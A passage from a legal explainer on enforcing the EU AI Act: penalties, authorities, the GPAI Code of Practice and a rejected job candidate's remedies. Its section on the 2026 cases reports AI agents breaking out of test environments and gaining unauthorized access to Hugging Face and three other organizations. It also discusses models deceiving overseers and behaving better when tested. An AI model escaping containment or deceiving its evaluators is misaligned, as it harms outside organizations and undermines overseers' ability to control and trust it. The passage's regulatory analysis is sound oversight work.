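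If a firm doesn't take adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the agent on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It must also notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their markets. If one of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure is justified.

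### Other ways to open a case

Article 80 lets the authority check a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk under one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3), if the authority has sufficient reason to doubt that claim. The authority can use the EU database to find systems to check. After such a check, a firm that sells CV scoring as a "preparatory task" would have to make the product comply with all the high-risk rules. The firm would also face a fine if it had misclassified the product to avoid those rules.

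Under Article 83, the authority can act on formal faults without evidence of risk. These faults include a missing or misused CE marking, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, failure to register the system, failure to appoint an authorised representative where one is required, and unavailable technical documentation. The authority first orders the provider to correct the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict the system or have it recalled or withdrawn, even if the system has never treated a candidate unfairly.

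Article 82 applies when an agent meets every requirement but still presents a risk, for example because it disadvantages older candidates in a way that no test anticipated. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk, so a provider with a complete file may still have to change its product.

### Whether a missing record is a breach

Article 16(k) places the burden of proof on the agent provider. If the provider can't demonstrate compliance in response to a reasoned request, it has breached Article 16, even if its agent would have passed every test. No standard for logging or oversight has been cited yet, so the provider has to show in its own way that it meets both requirements.

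To issue an order under Article 79, the authority must find that the system does not comply and be able to defend that finding. An organization's failure to answer a question is not enough on its own.

The employer only has to cooperate, so the authority must establish that the employer assigned no competent overseers or did not monitor the agent. The authority can still draw conclusions from missing records. For example, if the employer says two reviewers examined 200 applications a day but has no notes, corrections or access records from them, the authority may reasonably conclude that the reviewers did not examine the applications as claimed.

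| What is missing | Is the gap itself a breach? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, declaration of conformity or registration | Yes, by the provider |
| Logs less than six months old | Yes, by the company that controlled them |
| Older logs | Only if the agent's purpose or another law required the company to keep them longer |
| A written assignment of overseers | No, but failing to assign anyone is |
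| Notes from the reviewers' daily sample | No, unless the instructions for use require them |
| The name of the person who authorized a rejection | No, unless the instructions for use require it |

The last row follows the narrower reading of the Act. On the strict reading, that gap would be a breach as well.

The AI Office has some explicit powers that help when documents are missing. Under the new Article 75a, its inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms, ask staff for explanations and record their answers. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. The Office can also order an operator to keep all the data and documents needed for an assessment, which would stop a company from deleting logs after six months.

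Without an authorization record, an inspector could partly fill the gap by asking staff who approved the cut-off. But the head of recruitment, who knows the answer, works for the employer. Unless the employer belongs to the same group as the provider, it is outside the AI Office's competence, and a national authority has to do the questioning.

The AI Office may impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after a continuing breach ends. The company may have deleted its logs long before then, which can as easily help it if it is guilty as harm it if it is innocent.

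### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission alone supervises whether providers of general-purpose AI models meet their duties, and it does so through the AI Office. It has three main powers.

Under Article 91, the AI Office may request the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

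Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it received is insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate the risks they pose at EU level. It must consult the European AI Board first. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must state a legal basis, a purpose and reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to meet the two conditions that limit a national authority's access to a hiring agent's source code.

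Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the provider withdrew the model behind the recruitment agent, the agent would need a new model even if nobody had found fault with the agent itself.

As a downstream provider, the software firm may complain to the AI Office if it believes the model provider has broken the Act, for example by withholding documentation the firm needs for its own file. The complaint must set out the facts and the rule concerned.

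Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking a substantive rule, refusing access to a model, failing to take a requested measure or giving misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is punishable on its own, so the Commission doesn't first have to prove that the missing document would have revealed a breach.

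### How high the fines can be

Article 99 caps fines for providers and deployers of AI systems at either a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to most companies, and the lower one to SMEs.

In the table, the employer has an annual turnover of €2 billion. The software firm has a turnover of €40 million and 60 employees, which makes it an SME.

| Breach | General ceiling | Employer | Software firm |
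|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €2.8 million |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €1.2 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €400,000 |

Breaches of the logging and oversight duties belong in the middle row. The 7% tier covers only prohibited practices, although several papers cite it for these breaches. Article 99(4) refers to the provider's duties in Article 16, which include building a system that meets the logging and oversight requirements. It also refers to the employer's duties in Article 26, which include assigning overseers and keeping logs.

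The employer could thus face a maximum fine 50 times as high as the software firm's for losing the same logs, although the software firm has far more duties. The rule protects small companies from ruin, but it also leaves the company that designs the controls with less to lose.

The Omnibus extended part of this protection to small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines them as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If the software firm had 300 employees and the same turnover, the amended rule would lower its maximum fine for missing logs from €15 million to €1.2 million. With 800 employees, the maximum would be €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover.

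The new protection does not cover prohibited practices. The firm with 300 employees could still be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice, compared with €2.8 million for the firm with 60.

The maximum fine for giving an authority misleading information is lower than the maximum for missing logs, but fabricating logs would still hardly be worthwhile. The authority could presumably fine the company for both breaches, and it would count the deception against the company when setting the amount.

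Article 99(4) omits some duties, including serious-incident reporting and the fundamental rights impact assessment. Member states set the penalties for these, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. However, the AI Office can apply the 3% tier to the companies it supervises for a breach of any applicable provision. A provider that hides a serious incident involving its hiring agent may therefore face a different maximum fine depending on who made the underlying model.

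The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and any penalty.

Public authorities may face smaller fines than private organizations, or none, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A city council and a private employer could make the same mistake with the same agent, and only the employer would be fined.

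### What determines the amount

These figures are maximums. Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider the circumstances of each case, including the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. They must also consider the company's size, any money it gained or saved from the breach, and fines it has already received for the same conduct.

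The authority must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, cooperated, reported the breach itself and tried to limit the harm. It must assess how responsible the company was, given the "technical and organisational measures" it had in place.

This gives an authorization record some legal value even where the Act does not require one. Suppose the mail sub-agents at two employers each send the 30 early rejections. One employer has a signed mandate limiting the sub-agent to acknowledgements, notices the error the same afternoon and contacts the candidates. The other has no record of what it allowed the sub-agent to do and learns of the error from the authority two months later. Both may have breached their duties, but the employer with the mandate can show that it set limits and acted when the sub-agent exceeded them. It should expect a much smaller fine, or only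 a warning.

### Whether the authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact covered only eight of the 27 countries. As of 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees notified bodies. Twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law or a single appointment, and six had designated no authority.

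Some member states were still late in designating supervisors when more of the Act began to apply in August. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had yet to designate a national supervisor. In September, Cabas Arráiz's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (2026) still described member states as setting up their enforcement structures. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that misses the deadline, but these do not quickly put a supervisor in place.

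*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger count of about 2,000 authorities, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, and warns that each might interpret the Act differently. Most of the 2,000 are presumably existing product inspectorates, which the Act makes responsible for AI in toys, lifts or medical devices. They are of little use to a rejected job applicant, who needs an authority that oversees hiring tools.

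The available staffing figures for the AI Office cover only its specialists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit in July. Uuk's October newsletter cites a New York Times article that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people. The AI Office also has to supervise the hiring agents, assistants and other systems that the Omnibus assigned to it. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for this work, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any posts.

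No authority can have ruled yet on a hiring agent's logs or human oversight under the Act, because those requirements do not apply yet. National authorities can currently enforce only the rules that do, such as the prohibitions and the transparency duties. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, and these reports should eventually show how many states use their powers.

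### Whether weak enforcement empties the duties

Critics have good reason to doubt that the duties will have much effect. Providers of hiring agents assess themselves, and nobody will ask for their files in a country that has no authority or whose authority has three employees. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like.

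If an authority investigated one in 100 hiring tools a year and always imposed the maximum fine for missing logs, the software firm's expected cost would be €12,000 a year, probably less than the cost of a proper logging system. The employer's expected cost would be €600,000 a year, which is harder to ignore, but authorities will rarely impose the maximum.

The calculation leaves out the loss of access to the market, which can cost a software firm far more than €1.2 million. A single capable authority can cause that loss, because if it withdraws the agent in its own country and nobody objects within three months, the other countries must act too. A firm that sells across the EU therefore can't rely on the weakest regulator. Formal faults are also easy to check. An authority can ask 50 providers for their technical documentation in a morning, and it needs no further investigation to establish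 that those with none are in breach.

The burden of proof also helps, since a provider has to demonstrate compliance at its own expense. If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from that company. The high-risk duties are still a year away, which gives governments time to hire people, though many have already missed one deadline by more than a year.

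This reply works well for the provider's documents but much less well for what happens at the employer. To find out whether two reviewers really read 200 applications a day, an inspector has to visit the office, compare the rota with the access records and talk to the reviewers before the logs expire. An authority in another country can have the agent withdrawn, but it can't easily carry out that inspection in place of a missing counterpart. Weak enforcement therefore most undermines the duties on actual human oversight, where the Act also leaves companies the most freedom over what to record.

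## What model providers must show, and the first enforcement cases

The AI Office's first inquiries concern companies that make AI models. Shortly before the Commission's powers over these companies took effect on 2 August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. The Commission is now asking both companies for evidence, while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

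### Which models fall under Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would pass the threshold in less than 12 days. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

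The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

These duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of how customers use it. If the model behind the recruitment agent passes the threshold, its provider has these duties even though the agent only reads CVs and writes e-mails. The duties also cover much more than output quality, because a model that gets better at its tasks may also become more dangerous.

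### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into documents

Article 55 doesn't specify what a good evaluation looks like or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more detailed. Independent experts drafted it, and the final version dates from 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks signatories for five main kinds of evidence.

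| Evidence | What it covers | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | The provider's general method: which risks it assesses, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible | Within five business days after the provider confirms it |
| Model report | One model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead with it | Normally by the time of release |
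| Outside evaluation | Tests by qualified people who are independent of the provider | With the model report |
| Monitoring after release | How people use the model, and what it turns out to be able to do | In updated model reports, at least every six months for the provider's most capable models |
| Serious-incident report | What happened, why, and what the provider did about it | First report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

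In the framework, the provider defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. As with the risk file for a hiring agent, the provider sets its own limit, but it must record that limit in a document that the AI Office can later compare with the test results.

The model report applies that method to one model. The provider must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe how it decided to go ahead. This is the closest thing to an authorization record in the model rules, but it covers only one decision about the model as a whole. The model may then take millions of actions in customers' products without another entry in the report.

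The evaluations have to show what a model can do in practice. A model that only answers questions in a test may look harmless, then behave quite differently once it has a web browser and an email account. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code's list of capabilities and risk sources, which includes adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, fits AI agents well.

A provider does not need outside evaluation if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider searched for qualified evaluators in time and found none. The second exception is awkward because evaluators may be hardest to find for the most unusual risks.

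According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a provider's incident report to the AI Office must include the start and end dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the provider's response and a root cause analysis. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the chain of events without logs. But Article 12, the Act's logging requirement, applies to high-risk AI systems, and no equivalent article requires a model provider to log each action a model takes during a test.

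The Code sets a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This fills a gap in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not specifically mention cybersecurity breaches.

Following the Code does not prove that a provider complies with the Act. Under Article 55(2), a provider may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Code itself, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) therefore overstate the Code's effect when they write that compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty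 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly concludes that it does not.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which would have applied the code to companies that had not signed it. A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet all the duties in Article 55 and show in its own way that it does.

### Loss of control as a listed risk

The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code connects it with behaviour such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*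 also lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

This resembles human oversight under Article 14 but requires different evidence. The software firm has to show that a recruiter can stop the recruitment agent, for example by testing the stop button. The model provider has to find out whether the model might, in any product, deceive its overseers or work around restrictions. If it might, a successful stop-button test under routine conditions is weaker evidence that the recruiter can stop the agent.

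The software firm would therefore like to read the model report, but it has no general right to the full version, which goes to the AI Office. The Code provides for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A firm that wants more has to negotiate for it in its contract with the model provider.

The software firm might not find much about hiring in the model report anyway. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that the Code's list of four risks makes almost no reference to fundamental rights, except for a limited one under manipulation. The Code does include fundamental rights among the broader types of risk that signatories must consider. Still, a thorough model report could cover bioweapons and self-replication at length without mentioning whether the model scores women's CVs lower than men's, so the software firm has to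 test that itself.

### Commitment 8: names for risks

Commitment 8 covers who at a model provider is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the commitment's three measures. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and allocate four responsibilities. The holders shown in the table follow examples in the Code, which also allows other arrangements.

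| Responsibility | What it involves | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | Risk committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on their work | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit |

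The separation between the second and third rows matters most. A head of research who wants to release a model soon has a reason to consider its risks acceptable. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive who does the monitoring can't also run research or product development. The auditors check both and report to the board.

Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A provider whose chief risk officer had two employees and no right to see test results would fail it. Under Measure 8.3, which covers risk culture, the people responsible should take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. That is harder to prove, though a provider could show that staff know how to raise concerns and that some have done so without harm to their careers.

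The European Commission focuses on Measure 8.1 because it considers that measure most in need of clarification. Its report interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. Providers must state in their safety and security frameworks who holds which responsibility, so the AI Office can see this before anything goes wrong.

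Assigning these responsibilities is not the same as authorizing individual actions. Suppose a provider has filled all four roles, with ample budgets, and its test agent breaks into another company's servers. The head of research would answer for the failed safeguards and the chief risk officer for not noticing that they had failed. But Commitment 8 does not require a record of who approved the test, who gave the agent its tools or who decided that it could run overnight. Someone may well have made each decision, but an investigator would have to look for the names in the company's own files.

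A model provider that tests dangerous capabilities would do well to give its test agents a signed mandate like the recruitment agent's.

### The cases of 2026

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and compromised Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Tech Policy Press described this as the first publicly reported cyberattack by an AI agent acting unexpectedly and on its own. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and notified the EU of it under the AI Act. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

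The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the content in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

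- how providers protect their models, digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen at first said only that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

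On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting. The European Commission says the meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, technical developments in how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

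Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked the two companies about the incidents. Constantin, following Euronews, connects the incidents with the requests Virkkunen had described. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), following Bloomberg, dates the requests to October. The August letters may have been general, and a later round may have dealt with the break-ins.

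By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

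Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission still had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate each company and could open the investigations in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said it was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

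### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test

Both incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal dispute that Euronews described. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes.

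The wording largely supports him. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and an escaped agent does not supply anything to anyone. The Act uses "putting into service" only for AI systems and their intended purpose, which can hardly include breaking into another company. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

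The Commission takes a middle position, according to an unnamed official who spoke to Euronews. It would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "then it has an impact on the EU market". The official believed the Hugging Face incident met that condition. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

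The comparison makes a good case for having such a rule, but it is less clear that the Act contains one. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a "significant impact on the Union market", which resembles the official's wording. However, that passage describes a kind of risk, while Article 2 determines whom the Act binds, and a model can damage a market without ever being offered there.

Other passages give the Commission somewhat stronger grounds for applying the Act. The last sentence of Article 2(8) brings testing "in real world conditions" back under the Act, and an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, which seems to describe a planned trial rather than an accident.

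Article 55(1)(b) is more useful because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The drafters clearly had the period before the sale in mind. The companies can reply that the article binds only providers of models on the market, so it requires them to look back at development once a model is released but doesn't apply to a model that is never released.

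Recital 97 could also help the Commission. It exempts a company's own model from the model duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential for a product or service and don't affect the rights of natural persons. A break-in that exposes people's data affects their rights. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't extend the Act to a model that Article 2(8) excludes.

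The Commission's safest option is probably to act on models that the companies did release. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU and have Article 55 duties for them. If OpenAI later released one of the models involved, or a closely related one, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI took the escape seriously in its risk assessment. It could also ask whether the security measures that failed in July also protected released models. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

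The Code also helps here, since signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development. A signatory that skipped those assessments would have trouble relying on the Code as proof of compliance. But because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can't use it to enforce duties the Act does not impose.

A similar problem could arise with the recruitment agent once the high-risk duties apply. The software firm might test a new version on copies of real applications, and the agent might e-mail rejections to the addresses in them. On Scannell's reading, the Act's logging and oversight rules would not apply, because the new version was still in development. On the Commission's reading, they might apply once candidates in the EU received the e-mails. Data-protection law would apply on both readings, since Article 2(8) leaves other EU law in place.

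OpenAI's notification under the Act doesn't prove that the Act applies, because a careful company may notify an authority in case it does. It is also unclear how much effect in the EU counts as "an impact on the EU market", and whether one European customer of an American platform would be enough.

A fine for the July break-ins might also count as a retroactive penalty, which EU law generally forbids. The duties already applied to new models in July, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers. A security weakness that continued into August would be a safer basis for a fine. The company can challenge any fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could then decide whether an escape ends the testing exemption.

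### Evidence that comes from the companies

A model provider writes its own framework, sets its own risk limits, usually chooses its outside evaluators, and is the first to judge whether an event was a serious incident. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised this reliance on self-declarations in a 2026 open letter. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them.

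According to Uuk's summary of the letter, its signatories want the EU to verify claims, including those about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluating the models to removing them from the market. Third, they want the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

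Evaluation results are the easiest of these claims to verify. With access to the model, the AI Office or its experts can repeat a test and compare the result with the model report. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support such work, according to Mätzler. The check is imperfect because a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, and the provider may have changed the model since. But a large difference would at least require an explanation.

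The computing power used to train a model is harder to check from outside. The Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount, but the records that would confirm the figure, such as chip hours and training logs, belong to the provider or its cloud company. An inspector would need to compare both sets of records.

Unreported incidents are the hardest problem. A company may notice and complain if an agent breaks into its systems, but when an agent gets around a restriction inside the provider's own network, perhaps only a few employees ever know. Bot Mutiny, again following Euronews, reports that the Scientific Panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported. The experts also criticised leading labs for investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices.

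The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, such as the software firm behind the recruitment agent. The Scientific Panel can also vote by simple majority to issue an alert about a model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from the Future of Life Institute, explains that an alert allows the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider.

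Of these channels, the whistleblower tool is probably the only one likely to reveal an incident that left no trace outside the company. It works only if employees believe that reporting to Brussels is safe. An engineer who saw an agent leave its test environment may work in California, where EU whistleblower rules offer little protection against being fired.

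## What affected people and courts can demand

Candidate 2,317, whom the agent rejected because the CV used "rostering" instead of "shift planning", can act without waiting for an authority to find the mistake. The AI Act gives rejected candidates the right to complain and to receive an explanation. The GDPR adds access to their data and, in some cases, a new decision by a person. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over defective software, but it covers injuries and damaged property, so it will probably not help someone who has only missed out on a job.

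### Complaining to the authority

Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the person affected, so a trade union or a rival software firm could complain about the agent.

Under Article 85, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance. The article sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to a decision. The GDPR is stronger because a person can go to court if a data protection authority doesn't report on the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months.

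A complaint under Article 85 is therefore more useful as evidence of a pattern than as a remedy for one candidate. The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement. One complaint about a score of 41 gives an authority little evidence, but 30 similar complaints from women could start an inquiry. *Recital 170* confirms that a candidate who complains keeps every other remedy, including the right to sue.

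### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer, here the employer. The conditions, from the European Commission's *Article 86*, are:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
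- The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A job rejection should meet these conditions. The candidate only has to "consider" the impact adverse and doesn't have to prove discrimination first. If an AI agent refuses a shopper a refund, the shopper has no such right, because refunds are not on the Annex III list.

The employer might object that a recruiter made the decision and the agent only helped. The article covers any decision taken "on the basis of" the agent's output, but recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. To rely on the recital, the employer needs a record of what else the recruiter considered.

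The explanation must be "clear and meaningful". It has to tell the candidate what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's "main elements" were. A sufficient answer to candidate 2,317 might read:

> An AI agent compared your application with the criteria for this vacancy and gave it 41 points. We had set the cut-off at 60. You lost most points because the agent found no experience of shift planning in your CV. No recruiter read your application before we sent the rejection.

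The sentence about shift planning gives the main element of the decision, and the rest describes the agent's role. The last sentence is awkward for the employer, but without it the candidate would probably assume that a person had read the CV. The employer doesn't have to say who set the cut-off, because Article 86 concerns the system's role, not the names of the people involved.

The candidate can respond to this answer by pointing out that rostering is shift planning. That would not be possible if the candidate received only the score and the cut-off from the log. A description of the model would be even less useful, because a statement such as "the agent uses a language model trained on vast amounts of text" would apply equally to the candidate who got the job.

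In its 2026 position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, the European consumer organization BEUC asks for much more. It wants the explanation to cover the data used and how the system turned them into a result. It also wants the explanation to let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective oversight or proper validation, so that they can complain under Article 85.

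BEUC's reading fits the text on oversight, since an employer can hardly describe the agent's role without mentioning whether anyone reviewed its decisions. It goes too far on validation, because test reports are part of the provider's file, which the employer may never have seen, and are not an element of the decision about one candidate.

Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request. BEUC wants guidelines that would require organizations to give reasons for any refusal within a short, defined time. The article is also not among the duties listed in Article 99(4), so the penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law.

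The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The article is outside the chapter that legislators postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on those start in December 2027. A candidate rejected before then should rely on the GDPR as well.

### Two rulings on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment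 without human intervention as an example of what the rule covers.

If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the candidate can still demand that a person review the case, and can give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The employer normally has one month to answer.

In **SCHUFA** (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

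The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how the agency had produced the score, and the agency would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

In recruitment, a decision can count as automated even if a person signs off on it. If recruiters nearly always reject candidates who score below 60, the score arguably determines the outcome. An employer that disagrees needs records showing how often its recruiters departed from the score and why.

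The ruling could also apply to the software firm. The firm usually processes applications on the employer's behalf, so the employer is answerable for the score. But a firm that rates candidates on its own account and sells the ratings to many employers would be in SCHUFA's position, and candidates could send it their questions directly.

**Dun & Bradstreet Austria** (C-203/22, February 2025) settled how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

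The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

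The words "actually applied" matter most for record-keeping. A general description of how the agent scores people would not be enough, so the employer must be able to reconstruct how it scored candidate 2,317. The employer could rerun the application with "rostering" changed to "shift planning". If the score rose from 41 to 75, the employer would have an explanation that anyone could understand. That explanation would also be more reliable than the reason the language model gave at the time, which may not be what produced the score.

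That test works only if the employer still has the CV, the criteria for the vacancy and access to the same version of the agent. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so one run with each wording would not prove much, and ten would be better.

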